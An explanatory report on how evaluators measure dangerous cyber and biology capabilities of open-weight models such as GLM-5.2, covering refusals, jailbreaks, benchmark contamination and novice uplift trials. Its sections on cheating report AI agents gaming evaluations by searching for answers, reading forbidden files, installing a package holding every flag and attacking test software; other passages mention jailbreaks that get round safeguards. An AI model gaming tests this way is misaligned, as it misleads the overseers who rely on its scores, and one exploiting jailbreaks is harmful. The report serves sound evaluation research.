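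CAISI did not test a copy of GLM-5.2 without its refusal training. Doing so would probably have changed little on ExploitBench, because the model already attempted all ten tasks. But ten tasks are a small sample. If CAISI had picked them at random, seeing no refusals would still be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true refusal rate as high as 26 percent.

The omission matters more in biology. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions much more often than the US models did, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI recorded whether the model answered and in how much detail, without checking whether the answers were right. In FAR.AI's terms, it measured *c* but not *a*, so nobody can calculate the model's effective dangerous capability in biology from these results.

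Jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards, are not a reliable substitute for removing refusals. CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks and selected the most effective one for each model. With GLM-5.2, jailbreaks often made the answers less detailed, so an evaluator who relies on one may underestimate what the model can do. CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound because they show only how easily someone can misuse the model through prompting.

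AISI dealt with occasional refusals more easily, by repeating the refused tasks a few times. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes declined AISI's narrow cyber tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, which means working out how a program operates without its source code. If a model refuses a task 20 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of three refusals in a row is less than 1 percent. Repetition would not work on a task that the model always refuses, but AISI says that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models.

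For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of the closed models Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the companies' filters off, to reduce refusals and measure as much of the models' ability as possible. It did not remove the refusals trained into these models or into GLM-5.2. In separate tests of safeguards, CAISI used the public configurations, with filters on. The closed models' capability scores are therefore for versions that most customers cannot buy, whereas anyone can download GLM-5.2.

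### When one model refuses and the other does not

Evaluators without access to such versions may get a misleading comparison. For example, if a closed model refuses 30 percent of tasks and solves 60 percent of the rest, while an open-weight model refuses none and solves 42 percent, both score 42 percent. The closed model looks 18 points weaker than it is, and the open-weight model seems to have caught up.

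SaferAI encountered refusals when it compared GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks (those with both peaceful and harmful applications). Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. SaferAI still concluded that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind both closed models on cyber and biology tasks.

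No simple scoring rule fully corrects for refusals. Counting them as failures understates Opus 4.7's capabilities. Leaving out the refused tasks compares the models only on tasks Opus 4.7 did not refuse, which may exclude the most dangerous ones. Dropping Opus 4.7 from the cyber comparison avoids both errors but leaves one fewer model to compare against.

Other evidence still suggests that SaferAI's conclusion is about right. On ExploitBench, with the filters off, CAISI measured 40.7 percent for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 percent for Opus 4.8, compared with 21.4 percent for GLM-5.2. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* places GLM-5.2's overall cyber ability near that of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, released in December 2025 and February 2026. GPT-5.5 followed in April, so "a few months behind" fits. But the phrase is too vague to show whether refusals shifted the estimate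 by a month or two.

SaferAI's result is more informative about what people can get from each model today. Someone with an ordinary Anthropic account may get less help with an attack from Opus 4.7 than from GLM-5.2, even if Opus 4.7 is more capable. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos said that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". Any safety advantage Opus 4.7 has lasts only as long as its safeguards hold. The Next Web also reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request in two other closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

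### Publishing both results

Bowen and colleagues propose that companies report two sets of results for each model. A pre-mitigation evaluation tests a version that refuses nothing, to estimate what an attacker could do with unrestricted access. A post-mitigation evaluation tests the version with its safeguards, to estimate what an attacker could do with the public service. Some developers train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time, so they have no earlier version without refusals and would have to make one for the test. The two results lead to different advice in combination:

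| Dangerous capabilities without safeguards | Behaviour with safeguards | Advice from Bowen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None found | Refuses consistently | Probably safe to offer as a service or publish as open weights |
| None found | Often complies | May be safe to release, but needs better safeguards before a more capable successor |
| Found | Refuses consistently | May be safe as a restricted service, without access to the weights |
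| Found | Often complies | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

The first column matters most for an open release. Strong refusals can make it acceptable to offer a dangerous model as a service, but they don't make it acceptable to release the weights for download.

Bowen and colleagues reviewed company practice in early 2025 and found that developers rarely published capability results from both before and after safeguards were added. OpenAI did so for o1. Google tested only the safeguarded version of Gemini 1.5, and Anthropic reported capability results only for a "low-refusal" version of Claude 3 and 3.5, without saying how often it still refused. Meta described some cyber tests as "without guardrails", but the models kept refusing. Outside evaluators mostly tested versions with safeguards, possibly because they could not get any others. The proposal would therefore require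 companies to disclose pre- and post-mitigation capabilities to approved government bodies, using standard definitions and methods. Companies would give the public less detail where security required it, but would at least say whether a model had crossed a set threshold.

CAISI's 2026 tests of closed models include runs with the company filters on and off, but none without the trained refusals. With open-weight models, outside evaluators don't need the developer's permission to remove the refusals. They can do it themselves or download a copy from someone who already has, then test both versions on harmless tasks, as FAR.AI did, to check whether the removal damaged the model.

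## How much does training on test material inflate scores?

Unlike refusals, which lower a model's score, training on test material raises it. Developers collect much of their training text from the internet, where researchers also publish most benchmarks and many of the answers. A model can therefore learn a test's content before taking the test.

Training can raise a score in three ways:

- The training data may contain exact test items, so that the model can repeat an answer without working it out.
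- It may contain published solutions to similar problems. Players of hacking contests post explanations of how they solved each puzzle, for example, and a model that has learned from thousands of them may recognise a new puzzle as a variant of an old one.
- The developer may deliberately train the model on the kind of task that benchmarks contain, using practice tasks that resemble the test without copying it.

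Making a benchmark private keeps only its exact items out of training data. Published puzzles can still resemble the private ones, and a developer can train for a test knowing only its subject. *How to game the METR plot* makes this criticism of METR's measure of how long a task AI agents can complete. In 2025 the leading models were improving on tasks that take people one to four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks of that length. Public descriptions give each task's topic, and most were hacking puzzles or machine-learning problems, which developers have commercial reasons to train on anyway. Solving one more of the 14 tasks raises the success rate on them by about 7 percentage points. One METR researcher disagreed with parts of the critique but accepted that the small number and narrow range of tasks are among the measure's main limitations.

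Memorised answers are of little use outside the test, but practice on similar tasks gives a model real skill. A model trained on thousands of exploit-writing tasks is better at writing exploits, and so more dangerous in that respect. Its score misleads only readers who take it as evidence of its ability on tasks it did not practise.

The effect of memorised answers is easy to calculate. If a model has memorised a share *k* of the items and solves a share *p* of the rest, its score is

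*S* = *k* + (1 − *k*) · *p*,

which is *k*(1 − *p*) higher than it should be. Memorising a tenth of a test lifts a model from 20 to 28 percent, but only from 90 to 91 percent. Contamination therefore distorts scores most on tests that models still find hard. GLM-5.2's 21.4 percent on ExploitBench is in the range where a little memorisation would matter.

### Open models on private and public benchmarks

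If open-weight developers train on test material more than closed ones do, their models should look weaker on private tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares results from 8 private benchmarks and 9 public ones, using about 110 data points. Håvard Ihle, who runs one of the private benchmarks, announced the analysis in late May 2026, before GLM-5.2 came out.

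The analysis sets score thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 points apart. For each threshold, it finds the first closed model and the first open model to reach it and counts the months between their releases. OpenAI's o1-preview, released on September 12, 2024, was the first to cross several thresholds, and DeepSeek's R1, released on January 20, 2025, crossed some of the same ones. Each benchmark with such a threshold contributes a gap of 4.3 months, dated to R1's release. A pair of models counts only once per benchmark, even if they are first at several of its thresholds.

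By this measure, open models were 8–10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4–6 months behind on public ones. Both gaps were smallest around the release of R1 and have grown since. The figures exclude thresholds that no open model has reached yet. They show how long ago closed models reached the level of today's best open models, but open models could take more or less time than that to match today's best closed model.

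The analysis has several weaknesses, most of which it acknowledges. No benchmark had tested every important model, so Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether a missing model would have crossed a threshold first. The human authors overruled some of its judgements, always to include a data point it had rejected. Many older scores came from the models' developers, as did all the scores with which open models first crossed thresholds on Humanity's Last Exam. The first model to cross a threshold may also have had a lucky run, which is more likely to happen among closed models because benchmarks usually test more of them.

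Some of the private tests are only partly private. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. Testing closed models on ARC-AGI requires sending the questions through the developers' own services, where they could leak. Either problem could raise closed models' scores and so exaggerate the gap between closed and open models on private tests. Poor service from the companies that host open models could also exaggerate it.

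The public and private benchmarks also cover different subjects. The public group includes school mathematics and multiple-choice knowledge questions, while all three benchmarks classed as reasoning are private. Open models may be weaker at reasoning than at school mathematics, whether or not the questions are private. A cleaner experiment would split one set of questions at random, publish half and compare later models' scores on the two halves.

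The comparison can't show how many points contamination adds, either. If open and closed models gained equally from public material, every public score would be too high and the gap would stay the same. The gap is about four months wider on private tests, but this reflects only how much more open models gain than closed ones, mixed with the effects of subject and leakage. The wider gap is consistent with the view of Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, which presumes that leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than their US competitors because they want to appear close behind. But Interconnects calls it naive to think that overfitting explains all of the Chinese developers' success.

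### GLM-5.2 on a public and a private coding test

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on SWE-bench Verified, a public bug-fixing benchmark, and on PortBench, its own private program-rewriting benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0 percent. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0 percent.

To compare gaps at different points on the scale, it helps to use the statistical model with which CAISI combines its benchmarks. Researchers developed this method, item response theory, for human exams. It gives each AI model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

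*p* = *σ*(*θ* − *δ*), where *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The odds of success, *p* / (1 − *p*), are then e raised to the power *θ* − *δ*. When two AI models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds, which leaves only the difference in ability. CAISI stretches the scale so that 400 points mean tenfold odds:

gap in points = 400 · log₁₀(ratio of odds).

On SWE-bench Verified, the odds of solving a task are 0.810/0.190 = 4.26 for GPT-5.5 and 0.753/0.247 = 3.05 for GLM-5.2, a ratio of 1.40 and a gap of about 58 points. On PortBench, the odds are 3.55 and 0.72, a ratio of 4.96 and a gap of about 278 points. These calculations make the simplifying assumption that all tasks in a benchmark are equally difficult. Chance is unlikely to explain the 220-point difference between the gaps, which has a standard error of about 50 if CAISI's margins are standard errors.

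A gap nearly five times as large on the private test is what contamination of GLM-5.2 would produce. But the result depends heavily on the choice of GPT-5.5 for the comparison:

| Model compared with GLM-5.2 | Lead on SWE-bench Verified (points) | Lead on PortBench (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58 | 278 |
| Mythos Preview | 180 | 300 |
| Opus 4.8 | 138 | 134 |

Opus 4.8 leads GLM-5.2 by about as much on the public test, SWE-bench Verified, as on the private one, PortBench. If GLM-5.2 owed its SWE-bench score to memorisation, then Opus 4.8 must have benefited about as much. Contamination of GLM-5.2 also can't explain why Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5, the other closed model, by 80 points on SWE-bench Verified but trails it by 144 on PortBench. The simplest explanation is that fixing a bug in a large Python project and rewriting a whole program in another language are different skills, and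 that models differ in which they do better. The equation can't represent this difference because it allows each model only one ability.

Faults in the public test could also shrink the gap. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 of the 500 problems, all ones that the o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4 percent, or about 82. Some tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for. If no model could solve those 82 problems honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6 percent. Against that ceiling, GPT-5.5's lead over GLM-5.2 rises from 58 points to about 214, most of the way to the PortBench figure. But the ceiling can't be absolute, since CAISI recorded 87.1 percent for Opus 4.8 and 89.6 percent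 for Mythos Preview.

These scores can exceed the ceiling partly because a model can earn credit on a problem it did not fully solve. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI reports the percentage of relevant test cases that a model's code passed. PortBench scores are also percentages of test cases passed, so GLM-5.2's 41.7 percent could mean that it rewrote some programs perfectly and failed at the rest, or that it rewrote all of them badly. The equation describes the chance of completing a task, so the figures in points are only a rough guide.

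The results count against Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 ranks between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, since CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. However, GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.8 by about the same margin on the public test, so using private questions instead of public ones does not explain why CAISI and Z.ai disagree.

CAISI's overall ranking may be more exposed to contamination than this one comparison. CAISI lists GLM-5.2's scores on nine benchmarks, and only one of them, PortBench, is private. If GLM-5.2 gained more from public material than the US models did, CAISI's estimate of its ability is too high. GLM-5.2 would then be equivalent to a closed model older than GPT-5.2, which CAISI names as its equivalent.

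### Contamination in closed models

OpenAI first suspected contamination in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the problem description did not explicitly ask for, but GPT-5.2 recalled it in its reasoning, along with roughly which version of the software had introduced it. If the model solved all 31 only through memorisation, this added about 6 points to its score. The best score on the benchmark had risen by the same amount in the previous six months, from 74.9 to 80.9 percent.

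OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three closed models about every problem, taking up to 15 turns each time to draw out what they had memorized. A second model judged how much they revealed, and people reviewed the strongest cases. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one problem from a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a problem's description and fix when given only the problem's ID.

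This proves that the three models had trained on some of the material, but it doesn't show how often memorisation changed a result. It also gives no figure for open-weight models, because OpenAI tested none. Still, the models compared on SWE-bench Verified have probably all seen part of the test.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where the same procedure found fewer and milder cases. OpenAI later estimated in *Separating signal from noise* that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are also broken. Broken tasks usually lower scores and memorised tasks raise them, so a plausible total score can hide large errors in both directions.

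### Hacking puzzles, known vulnerabilities and biology questions

Many cyber evaluations use capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a player breaks into a system or analyses a file to find a hidden string, the flag. The puzzles usually come from past contests, and players have often published the solutions. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tested three older closed models on a collection of these puzzles from 2017 to 2023 and on five contests that were still running, for which no solutions existed yet. The models solved 14.4 percent of the old puzzles and 6.3 percent of the new ones.

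The new puzzles may have been harder. To separate the two explanations, Lee and colleagues told the agents for two of the models to rely on their own reasoning and not use any prior knowledge of the old puzzles. The number of solved puzzles fell from 49 of 360 to 35, a drop of 29 percent. That suggests the agents had been recalling solutions, but a drop of this size could also arise by chance. The instruction may also have discouraged the agents from using general knowledge, and nobody can verify that they followed it. The experiment makes contamination likely but doesn't give a reliable estimate of its size.

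Both cyber tests that CAISI reports for GLM-5.2 are public. CTF-Archive contains 285 difficult puzzles, and ExploitBench uses "post-2023" vulnerabilities. A flaw found in 2024 was new to models trained in 2023, but the training text of a model released in June 2026 could include the bug report, the fix and a researcher's explanation of how to exploit the flaw. ExploitBench gives every model the fix, so the concern is that a model might remember the method of attack.

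*Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) examined the strong results of Opus 4.8 and two other models in a ranking of coding agents run by the security company Endor Labs. Some scores were too high because answers had leaked into the agents' working folders or because models had memorized the fixes published by the software's maintainers.

The available scores allow only an indirect check of whether training on test material inflated GLM-5.2's results. GPT-5.5 leads GLM-5.2 by about 161 points on ExploitBench and 227 on CTF-Archive, well above its 58-point lead on SWE-bench Verified. If GLM-5.2 memorised parts of the cyber tests, that was not enough to match GPT-5.5. Memorisation could still have raised both models' absolute scores.

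Whether memorised exploits count as inflation depends on the threat. Many organisations run software with known, unpatched flaws, and a model that has memorised how to attack those flaws is dangerous to them. That memory would not help against unpublished flaws, so ExploitBench scores may be a fair guide to attacks on outdated software but overstate a model's ability to exploit new flaws.

Open weights make it easier to test for this inflation. Once Z.ai has published a set of weights, those weights are fixed, so their training data can't include any vulnerability or contest puzzle that appears afterwards. An evaluator could test the June 2026 weights on flaws disclosed later that year and compare the score with that on older flaws of similar difficulty. With a closed model, the evaluator would have to trust that the company hadn't updated it. The method works only with the original weights,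 since someone who fine-tunes a copy may add the newer material.

Biology evaluations have the same weakness. The multiple-choice questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy were public before developers trained the models of 2026. The facts behind the questions also appear in ordinary scientific literature, and a model that learned them there has real knowledge. An evaluator could distinguish this knowledge from memorised answers by rewording the questions and reordering the options, which would lower the score of a model that had memorised only the correct letter. Most published contamination checks concern coding and cybersecurity, so the effect on biology scores is hard to estimate. Tests that experts build from unpublished laboratory protocols avoid the problem of models having trained on the exact questions.

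### Agents that look up the answers

An agent with internet access can search for a solution during the test, even if it hasn't memorised one. CAISI distinguishes this from contamination of the training data, since it can happen even when the benchmark is newer than the model. Keeping the questions private or cutting off internet access prevents most of this, but cutting off access doesn't stop a model from using memorised answers.

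The effect can be large. When Lee and colleagues gave an agent a web search tool, its score on the old puzzles rose from 12.6 to 24.1 percent. They found 71 attempts to cheat, and in 63 of them the agent copied the flag directly. In one case it installed the benchmark's software package, which contained every flag.

Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's past records and found that in at least 0.3 percent of runs on Cybench, a set of 40 contest puzzles, models had solved the puzzle by looking up the answer. Only OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 did this, and CAISI found no cases among the DeepSeek and Alibaba models in those records.

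*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) found far more cheating. It gave 22 newer open and closed models web tools and 23 of the Cybench puzzles, at first without any rule against looking up solutions. The models passed 210 of 506 runs, or 41.5 percent. In 78 of those passes, the agent had searched for a solution or looked for the flag in files it was not supposed to read. Counting those passes as failures lowers the success rate to 26.1 percent. The cheated passes were 15 percent of all runs, about fifty times CAISI's rate for looked-up answers. Newer models and the ready-made search tools probably explain part of the difference, and so does a wider definition of cheating that includes probing the test software.

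The 15-point difference between the two success rates probably overstates the inflation, because an agent that looked up an answer might have solved the puzzle anyway. When Kouremetis and colleagues added a rule against cheating, the agents solved 36.0 percent of puzzles honestly, and under a stricter rule they solved 34.4 percent. Without cheating, the agents could therefore solve closer to 35 percent of the puzzles than 26 percent, and the original 41.5 percent was perhaps 6 or 7 points too high.

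Discarding suspicious runs can also distort a comparison between open and closed models. With no rule against cheating, Opus 4.8 passed 19 puzzles and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 passed 12. An evaluator who counted only the honest solutions from those runs would have credited GLM-5.1 with nine and Opus 4.8 with eight, and concluded that GLM-5.1 was slightly better. But under the ordinary rule against cheating, Opus 4.8 solved 20 puzzles honestly and GLM-5.1 solved 13.

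AISI has also found models trying to cheat in its own cyber tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports attempts in 7.8 percent of runs for Mythos Preview, the lowest rate, and 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, the highest. These figures count attacks on the test software as well as searches for solutions. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI says that its staff review the records by hand before it publishes a capability score, and that to its knowledge no undetected cheating has raised its published results. It also found that asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable.

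Reviewers can spot a web search in the record of a run more easily than a remembered answer. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) notes that existing contamination detectors rely on statistics for a whole benchmark and can't show whether a model worked out a particular solution itself. It proposes examining the record of each run instead. An agent that submits the correct flag without doing the work that would reveal it probably copied or remembered it. But a model that remembers the method and carries out every step would leave much the same record as one that worked the method out.

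## Does a high score on a knowledge test show that a model enables harm?

A model can earn a high score honestly, because it knows the answers, and still be of little use to someone who wants to cause harm. To produce a virus, a person needs materials, equipment, time and manual skill, and a written test measures none of them. Some tests come closer to the real task, but they cost more, so evaluators run them less often. For biology, the evidence runs from quiz questions to laboratory work:

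| Kind of evidence | Examples | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge | Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy | Knowledge of relevant facts | Whether anyone can apply the facts |
| Protocol debugging | ProtocolQA, BioLP-bench | Finding an error in a written procedure | Mistakes that people make while working |
| Troubleshooting | Virology Capabilities Test, TroubleshootingBench | Explaining why an experiment failed | Noticing the failure and carrying out the repair |
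| Long-form planning | Questions that ask for a whole protocol or plan | Combining many steps into one answer | Whether the plan works |
| Trials at a computer | Novices answer questions with and without AI | How much AI improves a person's answers | All physical work |
| Trials in a laboratory | Novices do experiments with and without AI | How much AI improves a person's results | Getting materials, avoiding notice, making a real weapon |

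SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* accepts that uplift studies would be the strongest evidence, but argues that tests of the model alone are still important, though weaker, evidence.

### Facts, faulty protocols and failed experiments

The biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy has 1,273 questions. For the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the biological-risk tests of eight AI developers in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They thought many of the Proxy's biology questions read like a science quiz. They suggest this may be because the benchmark's creators wanted to help researchers make models "unlearn" hazardous information.

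ProtocolQA, part of a collection of tests for AI research assistants called LAB-Bench, tests whether a model can find errors inserted into published laboratory protocols. Ho and Berg doubt that these artificial errors resemble the ones people make. They also point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. BioLP-bench is similar, but the model has to identify the mistake in its own words instead of choosing from a list.

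SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, often with images, about experiments that went wrong. The answers are meant to be impossible to find online, and many depend on tacit knowledge, know-how that practitioners rarely write down. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of the experts in early 2025. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that more recent models score 55 to 61 percent, as high as teams of leading virologists.

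The scoring rule makes the experts look worse than they are. In the test's multiple-response format, a question lists 4 to 10 statements, and a test-taker gets credit only for identifying exactly the true ones. Someone who judges each of five statements correctly with probability *q*, independently, gets the whole question right with probability *q*⁵. A score of 22 percent then corresponds to judging 74 percent of the statements correctly, and 58 percent corresponds to 90 percent. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask a colleague.

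OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench partly because ProtocolQA uses published protocols, which a model may have seen in training. Scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 protocols from their own lab work, none of which are available online. They then wrote questions that describe a realistic mistake and the failure it causes, and the model has to explain what went wrong. Twelve other PhD-level experts took the test to provide a human baseline, but a group that small gives at most a rough idea of how experts perform.

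In both troubleshooting tests, an expert has already done part of the user's work by noticing the failure, choosing the relevant details and describing them in technical language. A novice may not notice that anything has gone wrong.

Long-form questions ask for a complete answer, such as a protocol. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) had models explain how to perform common laboratory techniques that could help someone make a harmless stand-in for a biological threat. They worked on automating the grading because expert graders are slow and expensive. According to Hindustan Times, AISI was reporting by December 2025 that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. A grader can judge whether such a protocol looks right, but only an experiment can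 show whether it works and who can use it successfully.

Outsiders often can't tell what a developer's long-form result means. Ho and Berg give the example of Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25 percent, and Anthropic set its threshold at five times that score. This put the threshold at 125 percent, but Anthropic didn't say whether scores could exceed 100. As far as Ho and Berg knew, four of the eight developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing about biological-risk tests by June 2025. Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek all publish open-weight models.

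Ho and Berg conclude that a low score on these benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a high score is ambiguous. But a low score is a good sign only if the evaluator elicited the model's ability well. The ambiguity of high scores has become more important as models have improved. By mid-2025 the leading models had come close to the maximum on most public biology benchmarks, so those tests could no longer distinguish a model that is useful to a novice from one that only knows the facts.

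### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices can use the models' knowledge. The researchers, mostly from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, with backgrounds such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47 could program and had scientific or technical backgrounds. Most of them did a single long task, either with AI or without. Everyone could use the internet, and participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

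Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The interval is for a ratio of odds, and the adjusted accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, which is closer to three and a half times. The results on individual tests varied widely:

| Test | Novices with internet only | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
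|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | not stated | 25.3% | 32.5% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | not stated |

The comparison with experts overstates how well the novices did, because the experts had much less time. Some of the novices also had experience testing language models or writing prompts, which a typical member of the public lacks.

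The best models often scored higher on their own than the novices using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model reached 49.2 percent, nearly twice the score of the novices with AI. So a model's own score can greatly overstate how much it helps a novice, even when the task involves no physical work. About half of the participants reported being unsure when models gave different answers, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that many trusted the models too little. Low motivation may also have contributed to the gap, since most participants on the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers.

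On Humanity's Last Exam, the novices with AI scored 27.8 percent and the best model scored 21.1 percent. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to repeated exchanges between person and model. However, a few participants found full questions from this test online, so some of the gain may have come from searching.

In Long-Form Virology, a design task, everyone received the scientific paper that documents the method, and AI made no clear difference. Zhang and colleagues think the paper removed most of the work that AI would have helped with. But this one result is weak evidence about where uplift comes from, because the models did not receive the paper, some refused, and the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions.

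Nearly 90 percent of the participants with access to AI reported no difficulty with the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues name only closed models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, but participants could use a range of others.

### A trial with 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI assistance with laboratory work. The non-profit Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025, with some funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Previous laboratory studies had been short or had involved ten people or fewer.

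An independent statistician randomly divided 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into two groups. The 76 in the internet group could use search engines, databases and videos, but filters blocked AI tools. The 77 in the AI group could use the same resources and AI models. Before the split, everyone took a four-hour course in using language models.

Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Their five tasks were handling small volumes of liquid accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence, which models how a laboratory produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants learned the goal of each task but received no protocols, and they had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could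 try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the core sequence. The AI group had a somewhat higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance, with success rates of 68.8 percent with AI and 55.3 percent without.

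Other measures favoured AI more clearly. When Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group completed each step, except the last step in DNA assembly. The AI group also grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7 percent of the AI group and 62.5 percent of the internet group grew cells successfully, a statistically significant difference. But Hong and colleagues ran several such comparisons without adjusting for how many they ran, which makes a chance finding more likely.

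The participants could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added in August. All the models that Hong and colleagues list are closed, and the filters blocked other companies' models. The trial is still relevant to open-weight models in one respect, because the developers' safety classifiers were off, as they are for anyone who downloads a model. But it provides little evidence about the open-weight models of 2026, because even GPT-5.2, the closed model that CAISI considers equivalent to GLM-5.2, came out after the trial ended.

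### What nine completions can establish

There were so few completions that three more in the AI group would have raised its rate to 9.1 percent, about 1.4 times the internet group's rate. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting completions by about three-quarters or multiplying them by about two and a half.

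Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants on the assumption that 18.8 percent would finish without AI and 40.4 percent with it. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had low power, which is the probability of detecting an effect that exists. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent, the trial would have had a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. Even if AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17 percent, the trial would have had a 27 percent chance of missing it.

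After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches that of the first interval by coincidence.) Under the model, the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5 percent. The estimate for the whole core sequence is only 1.32, again with a wide interval, whereas a gain of 1.42 on each of the three core tasks would compound to nearly threefold.

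These estimates deserve less weight than those from an analysis planned in advance, although other versions of the model gave similar results. The interval is also valid only if the tasks of interest resemble the five in the trial. It doesn't cover steps the trial left out, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory or linking the tasks into a single project.

The trial rules out the large effect it was designed to detect. If AI had raised the true completion rate to 40 percent, about 31 of the 77 people in the AI group would have finished, but only four did. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports "some confidence there was not a large effect". The trial gives better evidence of how well assisted novices did than of how much AI helped them. The 95 percent interval for their true completion rate is roughly 2 to 13 percent, so most novices with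 mid-2025 models would probably have failed under these conditions.

Laboratory trials also have biases, as Ho and Berg warned before this one began. A trial can overestimate uplift if it supplies equipment that a real attacker would struggle to get, or underestimate it if the trial is too short or the participants are less determined than an attacker would be. Both biases apply here because Active Site provided the laboratory and didn't let participants study at home.

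### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

Some readers took the result as evidence that manual skill was the obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, offer another explanation. Their team from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA assembly task. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list and a suitable method for joining them. A competent model can make both choices from the sequences alone.

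In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had asked for the right ones. Only 12 of the 56 (21 percent) completed the task, so the laboratory work looked like the main obstacle. But many people had requested several pieces, and according to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29 people, whose plans could have worked, 12 (41 percent) succeeded.

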